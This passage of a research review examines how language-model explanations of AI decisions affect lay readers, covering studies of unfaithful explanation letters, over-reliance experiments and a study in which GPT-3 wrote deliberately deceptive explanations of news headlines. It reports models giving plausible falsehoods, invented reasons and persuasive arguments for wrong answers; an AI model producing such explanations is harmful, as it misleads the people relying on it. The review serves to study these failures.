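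In 86% of the direction errors across all four datasets, the explanation presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van Den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". In the loan data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described either effect correctly. A lay reader has little chance of noticing such an error, because common sense supports the false statement rather than the true one.

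Some letters contained invented reasons. When all three top inputs were in a student's favour, both Mistral models sometimes wrote about past difficulties, even to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini was told in its prompt that the prediction system hadn't used health, but it mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students whose health was fair or worse. In nearly half of its mentions of health, it presented health as affecting the outcome.

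These errors affected women more often than men. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding an employee's sex from the model doesn't fix this error, because the employee's work history triggers it.

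Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant accuracy gaps of this kind. But when Claude was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of its letters to white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part. The letters had a word limit, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

### Liking, readability and understanding

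Unlike Van Den Bulck and colleagues, who compared texts with records, Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with readers in *MAINLE*. Their system builds a small decision tree that imitates a more complex classifier around one case. One language model describes the tree's rules in words, and another simplifies the description. Twenty-five people with varying knowledge of machine learning rated a detailed and a simplified version from 1 to 5.

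The simplified version scored higher for simplicity (4.4 against 2.8), lack of jargon (4.0 against 3.1) and conciseness (3.9 against 3.0). It scored slightly lower for completeness (3.1 against 3.4), but the difference is small for 25 people whose ratings varied widely. For completeness, people rated whether they felt they had understood the reasons for the decision. Nobody tested whether they had, so the study measured only whether people liked the explanations and felt they understood them.

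Simplifying an explanation can also remove details that a reader would need to check it. In one example, the system explains why a classifier identified a flower as a particular species of iris. It describes the sepal width of 2.9 cm as "relatively high", which means only that the width is above a threshold that the system doesn't give.

Mermigkis and colleagues used a readability formula based on the length of words and sentences, and did not measure whether people liked or understood the explanations. The formula estimated that the raw outputs required about 22 years of schooling and the best model's prose about 13. It does not measure whether the prose is true. They acknowledge that studies with people are still needed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did study people, but it measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. It suggests that people with less experience of explainable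 AI may benefit more from the prose because they find the original charts harder to interpret.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested performance, but with language models instead of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a program's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use, and then both acted as judges. In one task, they estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the program's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanations. The explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

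Lukassen and colleagues also gave the judges prose about a different week. Accuracy was 45.8% with the mismatched prose, 47.9% with the matching prose and 45.0% with none. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.90 with the mismatched prose, 3.95 with the matching prose and 3.81 with none. The researchers conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content, but the effect of the mismatched prose on confidence was borderline.

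There is also reason to expect different results from lay people. The judges had the SHAP values and could read them, so the prose mostly repeated what they knew. Someone who can't interpret "−0.18" would benefit more from a letter, but a wrong letter would probably also do them more harm. A direct test would be to ask lay readers which input lowered the score most, and mark their answers.

### Accurate prose about poor numbers

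According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, an explanation of this kind is faithful only if the attribution represents the system and the language model translates the attribution correctly. All the checks above concern the translation, and He and Martens state that they assume the attribution itself is right.

Serafim and colleagues warn that the explanation may be wrong if their decision tree imitates the classifier badly, although they report that this didn't happen in their experiments. One version of SHAP calculates its values exactly for scoring programs built from decision trees, but other systems often need approximations.

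*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with what happened when researchers altered those features. The values correlated modestly with the size of the effects (between 0.26 and 0.28) but not reliably with their direction. Features inside a language model are very different from a loan applicant's income, so these figures don't apply to credit scoring. But a letter based on attributions that poor could pass every check and still be wrong about whether a factor helped or hurt the application.

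Lukassen and colleagues show that an accurate explanation can make a bad prediction look sensible. They corrupted the household's past electricity readings so that cold weeks had low use and warm weeks had high use. This made the program's forecasts unreliable, but the explanations still accurately described how the program had used the corrupted readings. Judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one.

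Even an exact attribution doesn't show what the applicant could change to get the loan. The applicant in the credit example might reason that since a low income cost 18 points, a typical income would raise the chance from 0.32 to 0.50, which is just enough. That isn't necessarily so. Suppose the program treats low income and missed payments as overlapping warnings:

- Income alone lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.32.
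- Missed payments alone lower it from 0.60 to 0.35.
- Both together lower it to 0.27, and the years in the job then add 0.05.

Income lowers the chance by 0.28 if SHAP reveals it before the missed payments and by 0.08 if it reveals it afterwards, which averages 0.18. Missed payments lower the chance by 0.25 if revealed before income and by 0.05 if revealed afterwards, which averages 0.15. The accurate letter gives these two averages. With a typical income, the applicant's chance would be about 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.40, and the bank would still refuse. With a typical payment record instead, it would be about 0.37. The applicant would need to improve both, but the letter doesn't show this.

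A counterfactual helps more directly. For example, it might state that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments and had an income of €30,000. XAIstories and MAINLE can both work from counterfactuals, but the language model may not use them well. In a sample conversation with MAINLE, a user asks how the classifier would identify the iris if its sepal width were low. MAINLE replies that it could be either of the other two species, depending on the other measurements, which the user had already supplied. The system could have asked for a specific width and run the classifier.

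### Explanations to act on

In an opinion piece with no experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by their usefulness, meaning whether they help people decide and act. Besides treating explanations as arguments, they would use language models as an interface to technical methods that are already faithful, as in the credit example. For the interface, they recommend restricted prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step. To judge success, they suggest comparing decisions made with and without the explanations, and testing whether people know when to override a system or ask for human review.

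People can act on a false letter as easily as on a true one, so being easy to act on isn't enough. An applicant who believed the distorted letter might change jobs and move house. Changing jobs would lose them the 5 points they had earned for the six years, and moving wouldn't affect the score. It would be better to ask whether the action works, which the bank could check by entering the changed details into its program. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they treat usefulness as additional to faithfulness and concede that an unfaithful explanation isn't safe to act on.

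This concession fits the interface proposal well, because a record exists and somebody can check the letter against it. But it also means the proposal doesn't solve the problem with self-explanations, because when the language model itself made the decision, there is usually no table of attributions to translate. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that traditional attribution methods require too much computation for very large models.

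Whether people can safely use an explanation as an argument, even if it doesn't describe how the program works, seems to depend on what they are deciding. A loan officer might read that six years in one job suggests a steady income, check the applicant's payslips and overrule the program's rejection. That would be safe even if the program had never considered the job, because the officer is relying on the payslips. An applicant deciding whether to clear a debt before reapplying needs to know how the program will respond. A sensible argument about what lenders generally value doesn't provide that, and acting on it could be expensive.

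*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* suggests that language models should challenge attributions as well as translate them, partly because the models tend to smooth over a system's inconsistencies. In the credit example, one useful challenge would be to warn that a higher income alone might not be enough. The language model couldn't confirm this from the SHAP table, because a program with no overlap between income and missed payments could produce the same numbers. To check, the language model would have to run the scoring program on a changed application.

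## Experiments on how explanations change what lay users believe

The experiments in this section test people, whereas most of the prediction tests used language models as readers and the faithfulness tests needed no readers. Researchers show someone an answer, with or without an explanation, and record whether the person accepts it. Some of the answers have to be wrong, because if they were all right, an explanation that made people believe anything would look helpful.

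### Watching people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant answered three questions while thinking aloud on a video call. One was a general question, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, one was about health or law, and one was a sum. Participants could send ChatGPT any number of messages but couldn't search the web themselves.

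ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they still agreed with it in 9. They were about as confident when they had accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they had accepted a right one (5.97).

The participants then tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

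Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step layout of a sum, others from citations. Four participants, most of whom knew a lot about language models, disagreed, and one of them thought ChatGPT had simply been trained to write things that look like explanations. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many users read a justification for an answer as a report of how the model reached it.

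### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then registered a plan for an experiment and ran it with 308 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions with two possible answers that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

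Theta was right on four of the eight questions and wrong on the other four. In each group of four, it gave one answer alone, one with an explanation, one with three links to sources, and one with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether Theta was right.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the share of questions they got right overall. Somebody who always agreed with Theta would have got 50% right.

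| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. Kim and colleagues attribute this to having chosen difficult questions, where the wrong answer tends to sound more likely than the right one.

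Explanations increased agreement with Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Averaged over responses with and without links, agreement rose by about 9 percentage points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance. For right answers without links, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 0.60). For wrong answers without links, agreement rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. That rise would not be convincing by itself, but the average over responses with and without links is stronger evidence.

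Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When there were no links, an explanation raised this rating from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. On average, then, participants found explanations of wrong answers just as good as those of right ones. They also asked fewer follow-up questions when they saw an explanation. Without an explanation or links, they wrote one for 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, and with an explanation they wrote one for 28% of each.

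Despite these results, explanations could still make users more accurate overall if the system is usually right. If the same rates held for a system that was right nine times in ten, adding an explanation to a bare answer would raise users' accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because most of the extra agreement would be with right answers. But the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept as right, would also go up. This is not appropriate reliance, because users would be agreeing more often whether or not the answer was right.

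### Links and contradictions

The links did more to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%, though the rise was not statistically significant. The two effects clearly differed (interaction coefficient −0.83). Kim and colleagues had found that the links were genuine and mostly led to accurate pages. Broken or irrelevant links might only have made Theta look more credible.

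Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, although each saw four responses with links. When Theta was wrong, most people who clicked still answered wrongly, but they were right more often (37.0%) than people who had links and didn't click (24.2%) or people who saw a response without links (19.5%). Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more suspicious or more careful to begin with.

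When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the links weakened their benefit by raising users' agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. The explanation also raised agreement with right answers. On these figures, links alone give users more right answers if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding the explanation is better overall, though it still harms the users who receive wrong answers.

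Some of Theta's explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. For example, one stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

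Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% of the time when it didn't, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have removed the explanation's added persuasiveness, without making people much more suspicious than they were of an answer with no explanation. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the three questions involved.

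### Confidence, length and reliance without explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. After reading the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did, so the explanations didn't convey all the information in the confidence scores.

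Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct. People may take length as a sign of accuracy because a person who can speak at length about a subject often knows something about it.

People also rely heavily on answers that come with no explanation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning problems and access to an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment varied whether the assistant was right but not whether it explained its answers, so it can't show whether an explanation would have made people more or less likely to follow the advice.

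In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, too, people agreed with most of the answers that Theta gave without an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong. Explanations strengthen people's tendency to accept the system's answers, but most of that tendency would remain without them.

### False explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of whether a news headline was true. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, examples from a collection of journalists' fact-checks, then had it complete "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for 40 headlines. They called an explanation honest if it argued for the correct label and deceptive if it argued for the wrong one.

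GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline. A program ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little repetition they contained. The researchers checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ measurably in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity.

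Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's feedback and could then change the rating. Some participants received only a label and others a label with an explanation, but everyone got both honest and deceptive feedback. The published results come from 589 people and 11,780 ratings. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations, probably because it also counts people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines.

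The researchers estimate that a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. In both cases the explanation's additional effect was a little under half the size of the label's, so most of the damage came from the label.

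The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that false claims may persuade because, like false news, they are novel or emotional.

A simpler possible reason is that deceptive explanations have more room to change people's ratings if first impressions are right more often than not. For example, if somebody initially rates a true headline at 3.5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by at most 1.5 points, but a deceptive one can lower it by up to 2.5. This comparison wasn't in the registered plan either, so the extra effect of explanations over wrong labels is the stronger result.

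Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the reason could be true without making the label correct. For example, an AI might call a headline about a new tax true because the governor has raised taxes before, which doesn't show that the new tax exists. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. When a deceptive explanation argued against a true headline, validity made no significant difference. Some readers apparently noticed bad reasoning for a claim, but there is no clear sign that they noticed bad reasoning against one.

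Participants who did better on a short test of careful thinking, which measured whether they resisted obvious but wrong answers, were not significantly less affected by the deceptive feedback. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, but the study didn't test their actual knowledge.

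The words "honest" and "deceptive" describe which label the explanation supported, not whether it was faithful. The researchers chose the label before GPT-3 wrote anything, so even an "honest" explanation was an argument for a conclusion the model had been told to defend.

### Ratings alone and side by side

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking whether people can detect unfaithfulness in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine that they were news reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, presented their suggestions in 11 styles. In some styles the model explained its choice before or after giving the headline, and in others the researchers instructed it to give a deliberately false explanation.

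Participants first rated the responses one at a time, partly by how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". Ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the styles, including those with false explanations. Participants then ranked groups of responses against each other by trustworthiness and placed the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones.

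Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may notice a misleading explanation when they can compare it with others, but tend to miss it when they see it alone. A chatbot user normally sees one response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to everyday use. Ranking also forces people to choose an order even if they see little difference.

The result doesn't show that people can recognise a faithful explanation, because Sharma and colleagues assumed without testing that the ordinary explanations reflected the models' reasoning. A model told to invent a false reason may produce an odd one, and readers may have marked it down for being odd. This would fit Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers can judge only plausibility. The study also can't show whether the explanations led anyone to a better decision, since there is no single correct headline.

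Participants also ranked responses with an explanation above responses without one. But in that comparison, the response without an explanation began with a claim that the model had thought carefully about its answer. Several participants found such claims off-putting, so the comparison is a poor test of explanations against plain answers.

### Two apparently contrary results

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study in which explanations seemed to help people answer questions more accurately. Participants saw part of a social network of software developers who had rated how much they trusted each other, and had to work out how much one developer trusted another. The 20 volunteers had basic mathematical knowledge but were new to this kind of problem.

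Researchers collected step-by-step explanations from three language models and removed the final answers. Participants' accuracy was 29% higher with explanations than without, and their confidence was 25% higher. These are probably relative increases, since participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

Every participant saw each of the 12 questions twice, once with an explanation and once without. If the version with the explanation came second, some of the improvement could be due to practice. If it came first, participants might have remembered the explanation when they saw the question again, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The paper doesn't report the order, so readers can't tell how much of the gain, if any, came from repetition.

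Participants may also have followed the explanations without checking them. The last line was missing, but the earlier steps could still make the answer obvious. The three models were right about 67% of the time in the paper's main tests on this network, so someone who knew nothing about the subject could improve a good deal by copying their conclusions. To tell understanding from copying, Wang and colleagues would need to report results for wrong explanations separately.

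In the other study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explanations did not raise trust. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms. A conventional planning program always produced a correct plan. The language model's plans were correct half the time, both with and without explanations, so comparing these two conditions held correctness fixed.

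Trust in the conventional planner averaged 5.68 out of 7 before participants learned whether its plan was correct, and 6.27 afterwards. For the language model without explanations, the averages were 3.97 and 3.85. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The ratings for the language model varied widely, so a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest that people care more about whether a system is correct than about explanations, at least when they find out whether it was correct.

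Unlike most chatbot users, the participants found out whether each plan worked, and they had little reason to become more trusting when they read in an explanation that a plan had failed. Kim and colleagues gave no such feedback, which may be why explanations were so much more persuasive in their experiment.

Chen and colleagues also report that explanations helped people decide which plans to accept. Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of two plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without. But the researchers had written the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. Participants read this verdict before deciding when they had explanations, but had to decide before learning the outcome when they didn't. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the reasons given. Even after reading the verdict, participants misjudged about one plan in eight.

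### When readers can check the steps

A lay user can sometimes find a mistake without knowing the subject. For example, a reader can see that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million without knowing the population of Brazil. The results for self-contradictory and logically invalid explanations both suggest that people are harder to persuade when the flaw is visible in the text. These results are probably the best evidence that explanations can help a lay reader judge an answer.

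The benefit was limited, because participants still accepted about seven in ten of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation. They did so even though the explanations were short and Kim and colleagues thought most people could have noticed the contradictions. Contradictions might be harder to notice in a longer answer about a lease or a medical test, where the conflicting statements could be several paragraphs apart.

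Checking the steps also doesn't help if the mistake is in an assumption. In the think-aloud study, one problem involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the board. Someone could check all the doubling and find nothing wrong. One participant accepted the answer at first, then corrected it after consulting a source.

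Nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers did not contradict themselves, and people accepted wrong answers most often when the explanations were consistent in this way. If better models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer contradictions to alert them to wrong answers. Readers can use links to find out that a consistent explanation rests on a false claim, which the text alone can't show them, but few participants used the links.

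### Limits of online experiments

Most of these experiments used paid participants, and none of the participants had much at stake. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants typically spent 15 minutes answering trivia questions for $3.75. Someone asking a chatbot about chest pain would probably check the answer more carefully, but might also be frightened, in a hurry or eager to believe good news. Chen and colleagues paid a small bonus for accurate judgements, but losing it would matter much less than losing a home or missing a diagnosis.

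How often people open sources also varies with the setting. In the think-aloud study, participants opened the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The think-aloud participants knew that a researcher was watching them on a video call, and many had asked for the sources themselves. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people open sources at home.

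These experiments cover only brief encounters with an AI system. Kim and colleagues allowed no conversation in their main experiment so that everyone would see the same responses. Danry and colleagues measured belief immediately after the feedback, so they can't show whether any change lasted. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might learn where it tends to fail, or might stop checking after a month of good answers. Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than a current system would be on similar questions, and it isn't clear how people respond to rare mistakes.

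None of these researchers measured whether the explanations were faithful. Kim and colleagues, like Danry and colleagues, had a model write arguments for answers chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, Sharma and colleagues assumed that their ordinary explanations were faithful, and Wang and colleagues used real model reasoning without testing whether it was faithful. Researchers would have to compare faithful explanations with equally plausible unfaithful ones to learn whether people would accept fewer wrong answers if models gave their real reasons.

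## Experiments on helping lay users tell right answers from wrong

In the Theta experiment, explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Several research teams have therefore looked for ways of presenting answers that help people accept right ones and reject wrong ones. Average trust is a poor measure of whether these methods work, because a company could lower it by putting an alarming warning above every answer, and users might then reject good advice along with bad.

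Suppose users accept 80% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning reduces these rates to 65% and 45%. Users now accept a quarter fewer wrong answers, but they have only become warier, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 percentage points. When half of the answers are wrong, users' accuracy in judging them is 50% plus half the gap, so it is 60% both before and after the warning. A useful remedy widens the gap, ideally by making users accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

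### Exam problems that participants could not check

Palod and colleagues divided their high school graduates into five groups of 25 and asked them to judge answers to entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They paid each participant $3, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

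The groups differed in what they saw with each answer:

- nothing else
- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

The main results are in terms of recall and precision. Recall, r, is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Precision, p, is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were wrong, these two numbers also give the false acceptance rate. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants accept 100r right ones. These make up a share p of everything they accept, so they accept 100r/p answers in total, and 100r/p − 100r of those are wrong. Dividing by the 100 wrong answers gives:

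false acceptance rate = r(1 − p)/p

For people who saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467/0.533, or about 53%.

| What came with the answer | Precision | Recall | False acceptance rate (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
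| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues also report the false acceptance rate directly. Their figures differ from the derived ones by at most about one percentage point, probably because the two tables cover slightly different sets of responses. Participants who saw only the answer did little better than chance, so the researchers seem to have found problems that participants couldn't check.

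### Whether the traces informed anyone

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their abstract's claim that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative". The abstract says the same of post-hoc explanations, and describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that helped people tell right answers from wrong. People who read a trace accepted 76% of right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. The false acceptance rate rose by only two points, and on the directly reported figures it didn't rise at all (54.0% against 54.2%). Accuracy was the same with traces as with two-sided explanations.

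The researchers also write that only the two-sided group both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. But in the figures they report directly, people who read summaries also did both.

The significance tests leave the question more open than the abstract suggests. They compare every other condition with the two-sided explanations:

- The answer-only group was less accurate (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and the trace group was about equally accurate (1.01, p = 0.93).
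- One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer (1.73, p = 0.017).
- The false acceptance rate did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and either the answer alone (p = 0.16) or traces (p = 0.14).

So the experiment doesn't establish that two-sided explanations reduce false acceptance compared with no explanation. The researchers also didn't test traces against the answer alone, although their claim about traces depends on that comparison. Since traces and two-sided explanations gave the same accuracy, that test would probably have favoured traces about as much.

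Even the significant results are fragile. Palod and colleagues ran 15 such tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. In a simpler comparison, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. At most, the data support the conclusion that one-sided arguments probably protect people from wrong answers less well than two-sided ones do, and that traces may also help. Confirming differences of this size would require far more than 25 people per group.

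Even people who can't follow the physics may get a clue from whether a trace confuses them. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They judged 87% of the answers to be correct when they found the trace helpful, but only 36% when they didn't. The reported percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. A confusing trace was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, and people responded to it strongly. Perhaps raw traces contain hesitation and false starts that a polished explanation leaves out. If so, most users of commercial chatbots miss this cue, because the companies hide the raw trace.

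Participants' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation reports the model's reasoning. Participants found the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had produced the answers, so they couldn't be a record of R1's reasoning.

The choice between traces and two-sided explanations also depends on how often the model is wrong. The two-sided group accepted both right and wrong answers about 8 percentage points less often than the trace group. If the same rates held for a model that is right nine times in ten, two-sided explanations would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It may do that much harm when the question is about a drug dose, but probably not for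 most homework.

### An earlier test of two-sided explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on general knowledge. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool other people.

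With no help, participants judged claims correctly 59% of the time. Those who read ten relevant Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time, and those who read an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) were right 74% of the time. Participants took about 1 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

These averages don't show how accurate participants were on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation got the claim right, including for groups that never saw that explanation.

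| What participants saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Every claim was either true or false, so 35% accuracy means that people accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdict 65% of the time. With two-sided explanations, this fell to 44%, but people also did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had got right, which were far more common. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for two-sided explanations and 74% for one-sided ones. Two-sided explanations had no significant advantage over the passages either.

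Two-sided explanations may have reduced over-reliance partly because they came without an overall verdict for participants to accept. Palod and colleagues, in contrast, kept the model's answer on the screen.

Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In 42% of the cases with two-sided explanations, people chose the side with the stronger argument. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That failure is a useful cue, but it comes from the weakness of an old model, and a current model might argue either side well.

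When two arguments conflict on a fact, a reader who doesn't know the subject also can't tell which is right without looking it up. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, ChatGPT's supporting argument put him third and its opposing argument put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia.

The sample explanation that Palod and colleagues publish has a different weakness. R1's answer to a calculus problem was right, but the case against it listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A model could write a similar list about almost any solution. Readers who don't know calculus can't tell which mistakes are real, so an argument like this may only make them warier.

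### Citations beside the text

The last group in the experiment by Si and colleagues saw the passages next to an explanation that cited them. Unlike chatbot users, they didn't have to open a link to see the sources, a step most of Kim and colleagues' participants never took. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they apparently read the passages.

People who had both the explanation and the passages did not clearly do better than people who had only the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the passages. When ChatGPT was right, people with both were right 87% of the time, compared with 79%. Neither difference was significant, but both are in the direction we would expect if the explanation swayed people towards ChatGPT's verdict even when they could read the evidence.

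When people rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on the passages in 63.5% of cases. Citations can therefore help someone who reads and understands the source, provided it contains the answer. For nearly one claim in five, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the rest.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to delay the advice so that people think about the question first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click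 a button to see it.

Together, these three delays cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. People's accuracy on those meals rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% people achieved with no AI system. Over all the meals, accuracy hardly changed (57% with a delay and 56% without). The three methods didn't differ detectably from one another, so the study can't show that answering first works better than waiting. People least liked the delays that most reduced over-reliance.

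Most people can recognise rice or potatoes in a photograph and have some idea which foods are starchy, so answering first gives them an opinion to compare with the advice. But someone asked to interpret a clause in a lease may have only a guess, and no good reason to keep it when a chatbot disagrees.

### Reminders, highlighting and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants attempted two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. All 400 answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the advice on the LSAT questions wrong half the time.

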